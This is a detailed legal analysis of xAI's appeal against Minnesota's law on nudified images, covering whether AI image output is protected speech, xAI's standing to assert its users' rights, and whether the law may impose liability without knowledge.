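It is less certain that the judges who issued the order considered the law unconstitutional. xAI could win its appeal just by persuading the court that Frank had misjudged the delay and should go on to consider the First Amendment. But judges are supposed to suspend a state law only if the challenger is likely to win, and it would be strange for them to do so if they thought the constitutional claim was weak. The order is therefore modest evidence in xAI's favor on the First Amendment and somewhat better evidence on irreparable harm. It does not bind the judges who will decide the appeal, who will have fuller briefs and more time.

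While the order lasts, xAI has what it asked Frank for in July and no reason to hurry. Delay now hurts Minnesota, which argues that people will make more nudified images every day that its law is on hold.

### The appeal after October

Little news about the appeal has appeared since October 2. The latest published item is Kosseff's Lawfare article of November 4, which treats the appeal as still under review. Coverage up to early December 2026 mentions no briefs on the merits, no briefs from outside groups for either side, no date for oral argument and no decision. Some of those filings may be on the court's docket but unreported.

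The Eighth Circuit decided the *Kohls* appeal 13 months after the trial court's refusal. At that pace, it would decide xAI's appeal around October 2027. It could move faster, since federal law requires courts to give priority to cases about preliminary injunctions.

### How the appeal could end

The Eighth Circuit could uphold Frank's ruling based only on delay and irreparable harm, as it did with Franson. It would again review those findings only for abuse of discretion. The October injunction would then end, Ellison could enforce the law against xAI, and the lawsuit would continue in Frank's court. The appeal would not settle whether the law violates the First Amendment. *Kohls* and *Maixner* make this result plausible, but the judges could distinguish both cases because xAI's delay was much shorter.

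The appeals judges could also decide that Frank was wrong about delay or irreparable harm and send the case back to him. Appeals courts often prefer a trial judge to consider an issue first, and Frank has not yet considered whether xAI is likely to win. The Supreme Court's decision in *Moody v. NetChoice* also supports sending the case back. The justices returned two cases about social media laws because the lower courts had not properly worked out everything the laws covered. There is little evidence for such an analysis here, with only one declaration from xAI and no breakdown of what Grok Imagine produces. If the judges sent the case back, they would have to decide whether to keep enforcement on hold while Frank did the analysis.

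Third, the judges could rule on xAI's likely success themselves. Many of the disputed points, such as whether offering an image generator is speech, are legal questions that need no further evidence. In August 2026, Judge Stras's panel ordered an injunction against Minnesota's election disinformation law without sending the case back. But the trial court in that case had already rejected the challengers' claims, so the panel was not the first to consider them. A ruling on likely success could favor either side. The Eighth Circuit could uphold Frank's decision on the ground that xAI will probably lose on the First Amendment, even though he never gave that reason.

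The judges could also ask the Minnesota Supreme Court what the law means before deciding whether it is constitutional. Federal courts must accept the interpretation of state law given by a state's highest court. In *Mckesson v. Doe* (2020), the US Supreme Court told another federal appeals court to seek guidance from Louisiana's highest court before deciding a First Amendment issue. Ellison's lawyers suggested that Frank do the same for the term "intimate part" if he found no clear guidance in state law.

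If the Minnesota justices held that an intimate part must be bare, or that "breast" does not include a man's chest, many of xAI's examples would no longer apply. But the state raised the idea of asking them in a footnote to its defense of the law's application to swimwear, so it has requested a chance at a narrower reading without proposing one. The definition lists specific body parts, which may also leave the justices little room to narrow it. They could not easily add an exception for consent or a requirement that the company knew about the image. The question would be worth asking only if the Eighth Circuit had already decided to go beyond the issue of delay.

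An appeal about an injunction does not stop the rest of a lawsuit, so Frank could rule on the state's motion to dismiss before the appeal is decided. If he dismissed the case, the current appeal would probably become pointless and xAI would file another on the claims themselves. He had postponed the motion only until he ruled on the injunction, and in September he expected to decide the constitutional claims "in the near future". No decision had been reported by early December.

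## Whether an AI image generator is protected by free speech

Minnesota first argues that xAI has no constitutional claim because offering an image generator to the public is conduct, not speech. On that view, xAI should lose before a court considers how many harmless pictures the nudification law blocks. Neither court has ruled on whether offering the generator is speech.

### Whose speech an AI image might be

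An image generator such as Grok Imagine has no constitutional rights, and neither side claims that it does. In his July interview with MPR News, Jeff Kosseff named three parties who might have some: the technology company, the person who writes the prompt, and the person who receives the result.

xAI trained the model and decided what it should refuse to draw, but nobody at the company thought of mocking the mayor. The woman did, and a joke about a politician is ordinary political speech. Yet she did not choose the emperor's pose or the folds of his cloak. The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that prompts alone do not give users enough control to make them the authors of what an AI system produces. That conclusion matters less for free speech, because people often express themselves with work that somebody else made. A man who carries a poster his friend painted is still protesting.

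The brother claims a right to receive information. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office held back communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it in writing. The Court relied on the rights of the people who wanted the mail, not those of the foreign senders. By analogy, an image could have some protection even if whatever made it has no rights. The woman could make this claim too, since she doesn't know what the picture looks like until Grok returns it.

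Kosseff thought companies clearly have First Amendment rights in expressive technology, but found the position of users and recipients more interesting. He guessed that courts would eventually consider the interests of all three, and that clear guidance would take "quite a few years".

### Minnesota's argument that Grok Imagine is a tool

In its August brief, the Minnesota Attorney General's Office reasons roughly as follows:

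1. A plaintiff with a free-speech claim must show that its own activity is speech or expressive conduct.
2. Grok Imagine is a tool. xAI itself calls it a "tool" and a "product", and its complaint describes the output as "images and videos that users create".
3. A company does not acquire free-speech rights because its customers use its product to speak.
4. The nudification law regulates whether a tool may have a certain feature, which xAI admits it can switch off selectively.
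5. The law therefore regulates conduct, and strict scrutiny does not apply.

xAI's choice of words does hurt its claim to be the speaker. But if users create the images, the images may be the users' speech, and the state has nearly accepted this. In the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026), filed in July, it wrote that the only First Amendment interests "arguably at stake" belong to users.

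The state's description of Grok Imagine as a mere tool also conflicts with its argument elsewhere that Grok Imagine disseminates an image just by delivering it to the user. A passive tool like a paintbrush does not disseminate pictures, and distributing pictures is normally speech.

The fourth step is the most doubtful. The law defines the forbidden feature by the images it produces, not by how the software works. The same editing function might put a man in front of the Eiffel Tower or remove his shirt, and the law forbids only the second result. An official would have to compare the picture with the original to know whether xAI had broken the law, which is usually a sign that a restriction is content-based.

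Minnesota answers that a law's purpose matters, and that this one is meant to address the abuse of nudity, whatever idea the picture might convey. It cites two Supreme Court decisions that nudity is not "inherently expressive", *Barnes v. Glen Theatre* and *City of Erie v. Pap's A.M.*, but both upheld restrictions on live dancers in clubs. By contrast, in *Erznoznik v. City of Jacksonville* (1975), the Court struck down a ban on showing films with nudity at drive-in theaters whose screens were visible from the street. And in *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), it held that a law that is content-based on its face remains so even if the government had a harmless motive.

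The state goes further and asserts that other content xAI mentions, such as dramatic landscapes and softened lighting, is no more inherently expressive than nudity alone. A court is unlikely to accept that, because the Supreme Court has said that the First Amendment protects Jackson Pollock's abstract paintings, which have no message anyone could put into words.

Even in ruling for the state, Frank described its interest as one "in curbing the generation of those images", in a passage quoted by the Minnesota Attorney General's Office. He was weighing harms, not deciding what counts as speech, but the phrase shows how hard it is to explain the law without mentioning what the tool produces.

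### The cases on code, guns and chatbots

The state relies heavily on decisions about software. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a hacker magazine posted a program that broke the encryption on DVDs. Federal law prohibits trafficking in such programs. The appeals court in New York upheld an order against the magazine because the order targeted the program's ability to unlock a disc rather than any information it conveyed.

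*Corley* supports only part of the state's argument, because the court also held that computer code can be speech and reviewed the order under the First Amendment, applying intermediate scrutiny. The law in *Corley* also applied regardless of which film the disc held, while Minnesota's law depends on what the resulting picture shows.

*Green v. Department of Justice* (2024) concerned the same federal law. A computer security researcher and an engineer who wanted to sell a device for editing encrypted video argued that the law was overbroad, but the appeals court in Washington disagreed. It compared trafficking in unlocking tools to selling lock picks for breaking into bookstores, and said the burglars' desire to read does not make such sales any more expressive. When the plaintiffs raised the example of a fifth-grade teacher who needs a DVD clip for a lesson, the court answered that the teacher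 could show the same scene with an ordinary player. Minnesota similarly argues that Grok's users can take a photograph or use Photoshop.

Grok Imagine differs from a lock pick used to break into a bookstore because it makes a new picture rather than giving access to books that already exist. The bookstore's owner is also entitled to keep people out, whereas an adult who wants to see herself in a swimsuit is not overriding anyone's right to refuse. The comparison works better for a man who uploads a colleague's photograph.

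The third decision, *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), is about code for printing guns. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office has described the decision in two ways. In July the office wrote that the plaintiff "did not allege" that its code was expressive enough for First Amendment protection. In August it wrote that such code is "not expressive". The July description is narrower, because a plaintiff who failed to allege something might succeed with a better complaint. xAI can also point out that the code in that case produces guns, while Grok Imagine produces pictures, which courts have long treated as expression.

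*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) is the only one of the four cases about generative AI. Megan Garcia sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, who killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service whose users talk to invented characters. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. Judge Anne Conway, of the federal trial court in Orlando, refused to dismiss most of the case. She wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the output was speech, and she let Garcia pursue claims that the app was a defective product.

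Conway treated the app as a product only to the extent that the claims concerned defects in its design rather than the ideas expressed in it, and she did not hold that AI output can never be speech. She also ruled that Character Technologies could assert its users' First Amendment rights, which is more awkward for Minnesota because the state says xAI may not do the same for its own users.

FIRE, a free-speech organization, supported an immediate appeal. Its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) describes the goal as consistent First Amendment protection "regardless of the means used for expression". The company agreed to settle in January 2026, before any appeals court had reviewed Conway's reasoning.

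Minnesota also quotes the appeals court in San Francisco as saying that tools for communicating other people's content are not content themselves. The quotation comes from *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software Group* (2019), which concerned Section 230, not free speech. A mother had sued a website after her son bought fentanyl-laced heroin from someone he met there, and the court used the point about tools to explain why Section 230 protected the website.

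### Restricting the means of making speech

xAI's complaint calls the law an overbroad, content-based ban on free speech and "the tools of visual expression", according to CBS News. The company's argument is that a state burdens speech when it restricts what people need to produce it. One of the cases it relies on is also from Minnesota. The state used to tax the paper and ink that publishers consumed, but only above $100,000 worth a year, so most newspapers paid nothing and the Minneapolis Star and Tribune paid about two-thirds of the total. The Supreme Court struck the tax down in *Minneapolis Star & Tribune Co. v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), although ink is not speech.

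xAI also cites *Buckley v. Valeo*, on campaign money, and *Murdock v. Pennsylvania*, on a license tax for people selling religious literature door to door. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office replies that the plaintiffs in all these cases were speakers themselves. That is true, but it answers a different question. If Minnesota had banned the sale of ink for printing cartoons of the governor, the ban would restrict speech even if an ink factory was the first to sue. Whether the factory could sue on the cartoonists' behalf would be a matter of standing.

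General laws often make speech more expensive without raising a First Amendment problem. The newspaper could not have challenged an ordinary sales tax on everything, including ink, on First Amendment grounds. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court let New York close an adult bookstore because people were using it for prostitution, which had nothing to do with the books. The nudification law is harder to defend as a general law because it applies only to services that make images and videos.

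In *Ness v. City of Bloomington* (2021), the Eighth Circuit held that taking pictures to support later speech is itself part of the speech process. Sally Ness was filming a mosque and a nearby park as part of a dispute over how people used them. A Bloomington ordinance prohibited photographing children in a park without a parent's consent. The court treated the ban as content-based because it depended on who was in the picture, and held that the city could not apply it to Ness.

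*Telescope Media Group v. Lucero* (2019) also came from Minnesota. Carl and Angel Larsen wanted to make wedding films but not for same-sex couples, and the state argued that its antidiscrimination law regulated only their conduct as a business. Judge Stras, writing for a divided panel, rejected that argument, saying that "speech is not conduct just because the government says it is". He reasoned that filmmaking involves physical steps such as positioning cameras and moving files around a screen, but that together they produce a film. Minnesota is making a similar argument about Grok Imagine in the same court.

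*Ness* and *Telescope* help users more clearly than they help xAI. Ness held the camera herself, and the Larsens planned, shot and edited their films to tell stories they believed in, but neither case involved a camera manufacturer. The Larsens' case shows that someone who makes pictures for customers can be a speaker, so xAI does not lose merely because its users ask for the images. But the Larsens made their own artistic decisions, and it is unclear who, if anyone, makes those decisions when Grok generates an image.

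The Eighth Circuit has also accepted some limits on making images. In *Animal Legal Defense Fund v. Reynolds* (2024), it upheld an Iowa law with extra penalties for trespassers who use cameras. The court applied intermediate scrutiny, even though the law singled out the use of a recording device. The decision does not settle xAI's case, mainly because the Iowa law applied regardless of what the camera recorded.

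### Editorial choices made by AI

xAI might also claim the images as its own speech by comparing itself to an editor. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws limiting how social media platforms moderate posts, Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the Supreme Court that a platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts under its own rules. A newspaper does the same when it chooses which letters to print. xAI also sets rules about what Grok will and won't draw.

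However, Florida and Texas tried to make platforms carry material that the companies wanted to reject. Minnesota is prohibiting material rather than forcing xAI to produce it, and xAI says it already rejects much of what the law forbids. The comparison helps xAI mainly where its rules are looser than the law, as they may be for a picture of a man's chest.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined Kagan's opinion but wrote separately about automation. She thought the First Amendment might protect a platform's moderation if people wrote the rule and an algorithm applied it. But if the platform's owners told an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and a language model determined what counted as hateful, she was not sure that any human with First Amendment rights had made the choice. Justice Samuel Alito, who agreed only with the result in *Moody*, raised a similar doubt about AI whose developers cannot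 fully explain its decisions.

Under Barrett's reasoning, xAI's ban on nudifying real people would be a human choice, even if software enforced it. A particular picture of the mayor in a toga would be harder to call xAI's expression, because no employee chose it. The majority also did not decide how to treat feeds that respond only to users' online behavior, and an image generator resembles those feeds because it responds to users' requests. In September 2025, in NetChoice's challenge to a California law on feeds for minors, the appeals court in San Francisco declined to treat all personalized feeds as expressive.

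xAI could answer that Grok Imagine has a style of its own. It offers modes called "Spicy" and "Unhinged", which the state mentions as evidence of danger but which also look like editorial decisions about tone. The company may not want to press the point. Claiming the pictures as its own expression would make it harder to describe abuse as something users do with a neutral tool, which could hurt it in the lawsuits over sexual images of children.

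xAI has also made a free-speech claim against California's law requiring developers to disclose how they build generative AI systems. A federal trial court refused to block the law, and xAI appealed. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* describes a brief urging the appeals court to uphold that refusal. The case offers little guidance on Minnesota's law because it concerns what a company must disclose about its product, rather than what images its product may generate.

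### What scholars say about AI output

Law professors disagree about whether AI output is speech under the First Amendment. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that it generally is. They thought an AI system's creators might have free-speech rights in its output, but relied more on users' rights to speak and to listen. On this view, some output is still unprotected, such as libel.

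A few years earlier, Toni Massaro, Helen Norton and Margot Kaminski reached a similar conclusion in the *Minnesota Law Review*. They found little in First Amendment doctrine that would exclude speech by machines, because much of the doctrine rests on the value of speech to listeners and the danger of letting governments control it. Both reasons can apply when the speaker isn't human.

Peter Salib took the opposite view in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024). When an AI system produces text or an image, he argued, nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating. Its developers have built a system that can produce almost anything, so no particular output conveys their message. A user who asks a question usually doesn't know the answer in advance, so the user isn't expressing it either. Salib worried that if every output had full protection, a law against models that produce instructions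 for making a biological weapon might have to survive strict scrutiny.

Tim Wu proposed a different dividing line in *Machine Speech* (2013), written before chatbots and image generators became common. He distinguished products that carry a speaker's ideas, such as a blog post or a video game, from tools that help other people communicate or perform a task for them, such as a telephone. Minnesota's argument depends on treating Grok Imagine as a tool like the telephone. But Grok Imagine turns a short request into a detailed picture, while a telephone transmits the words a caller has chosen.

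Salib's argument is more convincing about companies than about people who edit photographs. Someone who asks a chatbot to explain a war may not know what it will say, but someone who uploads a photograph of the mayor and asks the generator to add a toga knows fairly well what the image will look like and wants others to see it. The same is true of a man who asks for a nude of his colleague, so accepting users as speakers means including abusive users.

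Free speech protection for AI image generators would not make their images legal. The state cites *State v. Casillas* (2020), a Minnesota Supreme Court decision on sharing private sexual images, as proof that such images have no constitutional protection, but the court upheld the law after applying strict scrutiny. That may help the state more, because it shows that a law against sexual images can survive even if a court treats them as speech.

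### Whether xAI can speak for its users

If the best free-speech claims belong to users, xAI has to show that it may make those claims for them. Under the ordinary test, from *Powers v. Ohio* (1991), xAI must have an injury of its own and a close relationship with its users, and it must be hard for the users to protect their rights themselves. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office argues that xAI's interests conflict with its users' and that nothing prevents users from suing.

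The Minnesota Attorney General's Office accepts that overbreadth claims have a looser test, but maintains that the plaintiff must still be able to argue the case with "adversarial zeal". The activity the plaintiff wants to protect must be central to its own injury, and the plaintiff's interests must be consistent with those of the people it represents.

xAI's conflicts with some of its users make it a poor advocate for their right to make sexual images of people without consent. The Straits Times' *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring ‘nudified’ photos in xAI lawsuit* reports that xAI bans people who break its rules and has begun suing users whom it accuses of evading Grok's blocks to make such images. SpaceX has also warned investors that third parties might use its AI for improper purposes.

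But xAI can make its overbreadth claim without defending those people, because the claim concerns users who want otherwise lawful pictures that Minnesota's law also forbids, such as the woman who mocks her mayor. A business that turns away some customers can still object to a law that restricts the others. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), the Supreme Court let an Oklahoma beer seller challenge a law that set a higher drinking age for men than for women, even though the seller was not a young man. In *Virginia v. American Booksellers Association* (1988), it let booksellers assert their customers' rights against a restriction on displaying sexual material.

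Minnesota cites *Secretary of State of Maryland v. Joseph H. Munson Co.* (1984) for its stricter requirements, but the plaintiff won that case too. Munson, a professional fundraiser, challenged a limit on how much charities could spend on raising money. The Supreme Court let the company rely on the charities' free-speech rights even though the company was suing partly to protect its own fees. So xAI's commercial motive is not a reason to refuse it standing.

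The state's objection is stronger for pictures that xAI would refuse to make anyway. xAI objects that the law has no exception for consent, but the company's own rule against "nudifying real persons", as the state quotes it from xAI's declaration, has none either. If Grok would refuse a woman's request for a nude of herself even without the law, blocking the law would not get her the picture. xAI can speak more credibly for a user who wants a picture of a shirtless politician or someone in a swimsuit, if its rules allow those.

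Ticong reported an increase in moderation of Minnesota users' prompts. That moderation may now block lawful pictures that xAI used to permit. To the extent that it does, the company and its users want the same thing.

The Eighth Circuit has faced a related argument in *NetChoice v. Griffin*, an appeal over Arkansas's age-verification law for social media. Arkansas contends that a trade association cannot assert the free-speech rights of its member companies and their users. TechNet, an industry group that supports NetChoice, warned that accepting this argument would set a dangerous precedent for constitutional rights online. NetChoice's connection to users is less direct than xAI's, because it represents the companies that serve them. If the court lets NetChoice assert users' rights, it would therefore be hard to stop xAI from doing the same. A ruling against NetChoice might rest on its indirect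 connection to users, which would leave the question open for xAI.

Minnesota is right that users could sue for themselves. In *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy v. Virginia Citizens Consumer Council* (1976), consumers won a challenge to a ban on advertising drug prices, although the ban applied to pharmacists. But a Grok user has little reason to pay for a federal lawsuit over a missing editing feature, and does not risk a $500,000 penalty. xAI could ask to add a user as a plaintiff, perhaps a satirist who can no longer use Grok to make certain pictures. The state could still dispute whether that user had a right to this particular tool, but it could no longer object that the wrong party was making the argument.

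## Whether an AI company can be liable without knowing of the violation

Even if a court accepts xAI's free-speech claim, Minnesota could probably still penalize companies that knowingly supply fake nudes of real people. The nudification law goes further, because a company can be penalized even for an image it didn't know about and had tried to prevent. According to Kosseff's Lawfare article, the appeal may settle whether such liability is valid.

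In his July interview with MPR News, Kosseff thought xAI had strong arguments. The first he gave was that the law applies regardless of the provider's state of mind. He called the law's goal noble but asked whether it would have a chilling effect on the whole technology. As he described xAI's position, a company has no business case for offering the tool in Minnesota if it faces half a million dollars per image regardless of what it does. He also thought Minnesota probably had a stronger case than California had for its election deepfake law, because a law on intimate images is easier to defend than one on political speech.

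Neither Judge Frank nor the Eighth Circuit has ruled on this question in xAI's case. But the Supreme Court and the Eighth Circuit have both addressed it in earlier cases about people who sold books and videos.

### A bookseller who had not read the book

Eleazer Smith, a Los Angeles bookstore owner, was sentenced to 30 days in jail in 1956 over a pulp novel called *Sweeter Than Life*. He had never read it, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's entry on *Smith v. California*. A city ordinance banned keeping an obscene book in a store, and the California courts applied it whether or not the owner knew what was in the book.

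The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the bookseller in *Smith v. California* (1959). Justice Brennan assumed that the novel was obscene and therefore unprotected by the First Amendment, but he worried about the other books in the shop. An owner who could be jailed for any obscene book in stock, even one he had not read, would "restrict the books he sells to those he has inspected", and nobody can read everything. Customers would then lose access to books that the state had no power to ban.

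Prosecutors had compared the ordinance to food and drug laws, which can punish a distributor for selling contaminated food however careful he was. Brennan did not object to those laws. An overcautious grocer may throw out some good food, but the Constitution does not protect the sale of groceries as it protects the sale of books. If a court accepted Minnesota's argument that Grok Imagine is only a tool, the rule for groceries rather than the one for books would apply to the image generator.

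The prosecution also warned that booksellers would lie about what they had read. Brennan answered that a prosecutor does not need a witness who saw the bookseller reading the book, since the circumstances may show that he knew what it contained. He declined to decide exactly what mental state a law must require, or whether a state could make a bookseller investigate a suspicious book. The Court was considering only a law that eliminated "all mental elements from the crime". The nudification law seems to fit that description, except that it is civil.

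Justice Hugo Black agreed that Smith should go free but thought the decision gave booksellers little protection. He wrote that a legislature could get around it by adding a few words to its old censorship law. Minnesota's legislature could amend the nudification law in the same way, just as it added "reckless disregard" to the election deepfake law in 2024.

### Images that have no constitutional protection

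Minnesota faces the scienter problem even for sexual images of children, which the First Amendment does not protect, because Smith's novel had no protection either. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Supreme Court upheld a New York law against distributing sexual material that involves children, but added that a state may not impose criminal responsibility without some element of scienter.

The Court later distinguished producers from distributors in a way that could help Minnesota. In *United States v. X-Citement Video* (1994), it read a federal law against shipping or receiving sexual films of minors to require knowledge that the performer was under 18. The justices noted that Congress had treated producers of such films more strictly, which they thought reasonable because a producer can check a performer's age more easily than a distributor can. The Eighth Circuit held in *United States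 v. Pliego* (2009) that a producer who honestly mistakes a child for an adult has no First Amendment defense.

Minnesota could argue that xAI is the producer of Grok's images and should bear the same risk. The comparison is only partly fair, because a film producer meets the performer and can ask for identification, while Grok receives an uploaded photograph and a sentence of instructions. The producer in *Pliego* also had to know that he was making a sexual film, and he could be mistaken only about the performer's age. Under Minnesota's law, a company may be liable even if no one there knows that the image exists.

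### The Eighth Circuit's decision on violent videos

The closest precedent is the Eighth Circuit's *Video Software Dealers Association v. Webster* (1992). Missouri had prohibited stores from renting or selling certain violent videos to anyone under 17 and required them to keep those videos in a separate area. A violation was an "infraction", which Missouri did not classify as a crime, and the maximum fine was $200.

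Judge George Fagg, writing for a unanimous panel, held the law unconstitutional for three independent reasons. It was not narrowly tailored, it was too vague because it never defined violence, and it imposed strict liability. On strict liability, he followed *Smith* closely. He reasoned that store owners would have to watch every tape and would stop stocking those they had not watched, including films the law was not meant to cover.

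Missouri replied that a knowledge requirement was unnecessary because an infraction is not a crime. Fagg disagreed and called the law "quasi-criminal", since it was in the state's criminal code and carried a fine. He added that, in any event, "any statute that chills the exercise of First Amendment rights" must contain a knowledge element.

Read literally, that sentence would decide the issue in xAI's favor once the company showed that the law chills protected speech. An Eighth Circuit panel must follow earlier panels' holdings unless the full court or the Supreme Court has overruled them. But Minnesota has ways to distinguish *Webster*. Fagg had already found the Missouri law quasi-criminal, so a later panel could treat his broader sentence as a remark he did not need to make. Minnesota's law is outside the criminal code. Missouri was also restricting films that the First Amendment fully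 protected, while many of the images Minnesota wants to stop have no such protection. *Smith* makes that last difference less important, though.

*Webster* also limits a federal court's ability to save the law by interpreting it narrowly. Missouri asked the judges to read a knowledge requirement into its statute, but Fagg answered that they had no authority to do so because no state court had interpreted it that way. Minnesota's own courts could still read some awareness into the nudification law's word "allow". The Minnesota Attorney General's Office notes in its August brief that the court must consider any narrower reading offered by the agency that enforces a law. But in responding to the scienter objection, the office offers no such reading and defends the law as strict.

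### Recklessness and the difference between civil and criminal cases

The Supreme Court's latest major decision on mental states and speech is *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023). Over two years, Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met. In some, he wrote about her dying, and he opened new accounts whenever she blocked him. Colorado convicted him by showing only that a reasonable person would find the messages threatening. Justice Kagan's opinion for the Court held that the state also had to prove that Counterman consciously disregarded a substantial risk that people would take his words as threats.

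Kagan, like Brennan, was concerned about the effect on other speakers. The Constitution does not protect true threats, but a person who fears that a jury will misread an angry joke may say nothing. Requiring proof of recklessness protects such people but also makes some real threats harder to punish. Kagan thought recklessness was a reasonable compromise and did not require proof that Counterman wanted to frighten the singer.

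In obscenity cases, the government must prove that the defendant was aware of "the character and nature" of what he distributed, according to Criminal Legal News's summary of the rule that Kagan discussed. A seller who knows what a film shows cannot escape liability by saying he thought it was legal. By the same logic, xAI would need to know, or to disregard a substantial risk, that Grok was exposing an identifiable person's body, but would not need to know that Minnesota counts an inner thigh as an intimate part.

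*Smith*, *Ferber* and *Counterman* were all criminal cases, and the nudification law carries no jail time. Minnesota could argue that a civil penalty on a large company is less likely to deter speech than the threat of jail. However, Kagan wrote that the state-of-mind rules for defamation and incitement apply in civil as well as criminal cases. The defamation rule comes from *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), in which an Alabama jury had awarded a city commissioner $500,000 over an advertisement. That was a thousand times the largest fine under Alabama's criminal libel law, and the Supreme Court observed that the fear of such awards may inhibit speakers more than the fear of prosecution. Minnesota's maximum penalty for a single violation is also $500,000, which is 2,500 times the fine in *Webster*.

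Civil cases can use a lower standard than recklessness. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Supreme Court let states award damages to private individuals who prove that a publisher was negligent in printing a damaging falsehood about them. States could not impose liability without fault, and punitive damages still required knowledge of the falsehood or recklessness. The Court later relaxed the rule on punitive damages for speech about purely private matters, which would presumably include a fake nude of an office worker.

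Copyright is a better example for Minnesota. A magazine can be liable for infringement even if it is engaged in speech and honestly believes it has licensed the photograph it prints. But Congress tied the amount of statutory damages to the infringer's state of mind. A copyright owner who chooses those damages can ordinarily get up to $30,000 for each work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful, and a court can reduce the award to $200 if the infringer had no reason to know it was infringing. Minnesota's law sets the same maximum whatever the violator knew.

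If the Eighth Circuit treated the images as speech and borrowed from defamation law, it would probably allow Minnesota to let a woman recover her actual losses from a careless company. The court would be much more likely to allow large penalties payable to the state if Minnesota had to prove that the company was reckless.

### How far a generator resembles a bookstore

A bookseller can only decide whether to sell a book that someone else has written, whereas xAI's system makes each picture at a user's request, and xAI can change how the system behaves. It is therefore fairer to hold xAI responsible for Grok's pictures than to hold the bookseller in *Smith* responsible for a novel's contents. But *Smith* rests on the public's access to lawful books, not on fairness to the bookseller. If strict liability makes xAI block lawful pictures, users lose access to them regardless of how much control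 xAI has over Grok.

Smith could not read his whole stock, but software can check every image before a user sees it. The software is less reliable than a person who has read a book, because it only estimates what an image shows. A filter might calculate a 90% chance that an image shows a forbidden body part, and the company must set in advance the percentage at which to block. A low threshold lets fewer prohibited images through but blocks many permitted ones.

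Even human inspection might not be as hopeless for xAI as it was for Smith. Grok made 4.6 million images on X in 11 days last winter. If Minnesotans' share of those images matched their share of the world's population, it would be about 290 a day, which one person could check in less than an hour at ten seconds each. Minnesotans probably use Grok more than the average person on Earth does, but at ten times that rate the work would still take only about eight hours a day. The estimate leaves out the separate Grok app and any growth since January. Users would also have to accept delays and let a stranger look at their photos, and the reviewer often couldn't tell whether a face belonged to a real person.

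xAI's resources are not the whole issue, because a court hearing its facial challenge must also consider the other companies the law covers. Some developers publish image models that people download and run on their own computers. Such a developer never sees the requests or the pictures and cannot add a filter later to copies that people already have. It is in a worse position than Smith, who at least had the books in his shop and could have opened one.

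Some apps are built to undress people. The brief from the Minnesota Attorney General's Office quotes testimony that some advertise with the slogan "Undress Any Girl You Want". A scienter requirement, meaning proof of knowledge or intent, would do little to protect their owners, because the slogan is evidence of both. The requirement matters most for general-purpose products such as Grok Imagine, whose owners know that some users will abuse them but usually do not know which ones.

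### What Minnesota says about xAI's knowledge

xAI told the trial court that the law's "strict-liability regime" would chill companies that forbid nudification and enforce their rules. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office responds in a single paragraph that cites no cases. It points out that xAI itself counted the accounts it suspended and the reports it made, so the company plainly knows how to find illegal uses. It "cannot play the proverbial ostrich", the brief continues, and disclaim the "natural and probable consequences" of what it built.

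This is a good argument that xAI may have been reckless. A company that keeps such counts knows its product has a problem, and a jury could find that it kept offering the product without adequate protections. But the argument supports a law that requires recklessness, which Minnesota could then prove against xAI. It does not show why the state needs to penalize a company that has not been reckless.

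In law, the ostrich comparison also refers to willful blindness, which fits xAI poorly. Courts treat a willfully blind person as if he knew the truth. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court required proof that the defendant believed a fact was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. xAI's counts show that it looked for violations, but not whether it looked hard enough.

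Minnesota also says its law has to satisfy only intermediate scrutiny, which it calls a "forgiving framework". That argument may not answer *Webster*, because Fagg discussed strict liability separately from whether the Missouri law was narrowly tailored, and his rule applied to any law that chills protected speech. *Smith* did not use levels of scrutiny. But the state's brief treats xAI's scienter objection as one of several complaints that the law covers too much. If xAI has presented it to the appeals court only in that way, the judges might weigh it along with the others and never decide whether scienter is a separate requirement.

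The state also replies that xAI admits it can switch the feature off selectively. If xAI could turn off only the production of unlawful images, the public would lose nothing under strict liability. But if the switch disables the editing of people's bodies more generally, it also stops lawful edits. *Smith* was about the same kind of loss, because the bookseller could have avoided jail by removing all his novels, including the lawful ones.

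### Grokster and the Cox decision

The Minnesota Attorney General's Office cites *MGM v. Grokster* (2005) to justify targeting toolmakers. Grokster and StreamCast gave away software that let people copy files from each other's computers, and users exchanged enormous amounts of pirated music and film. The office quotes the Supreme Court's observation that, when so many people infringe, suing the distributor may be "the only practical alternative". Minnesota says the same is true of nudification because the state cannot find and sue every user.

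The quotation supports the state's reason for regulating toolmakers, but *Grokster* helps xAI on scienter. The justices made the companies liable because there was evidence that they had set out to promote infringement. The companies had sought out former users of Napster, an earlier file-sharing service shut down by the courts, and had not tried to filter out copyrighted files. The Court said that merely knowing about infringement would not be enough. It added in a footnote that, without other evidence of intent, the distributor of a product with substantial lawful uses would not be liable for failing to take steps against infringement.

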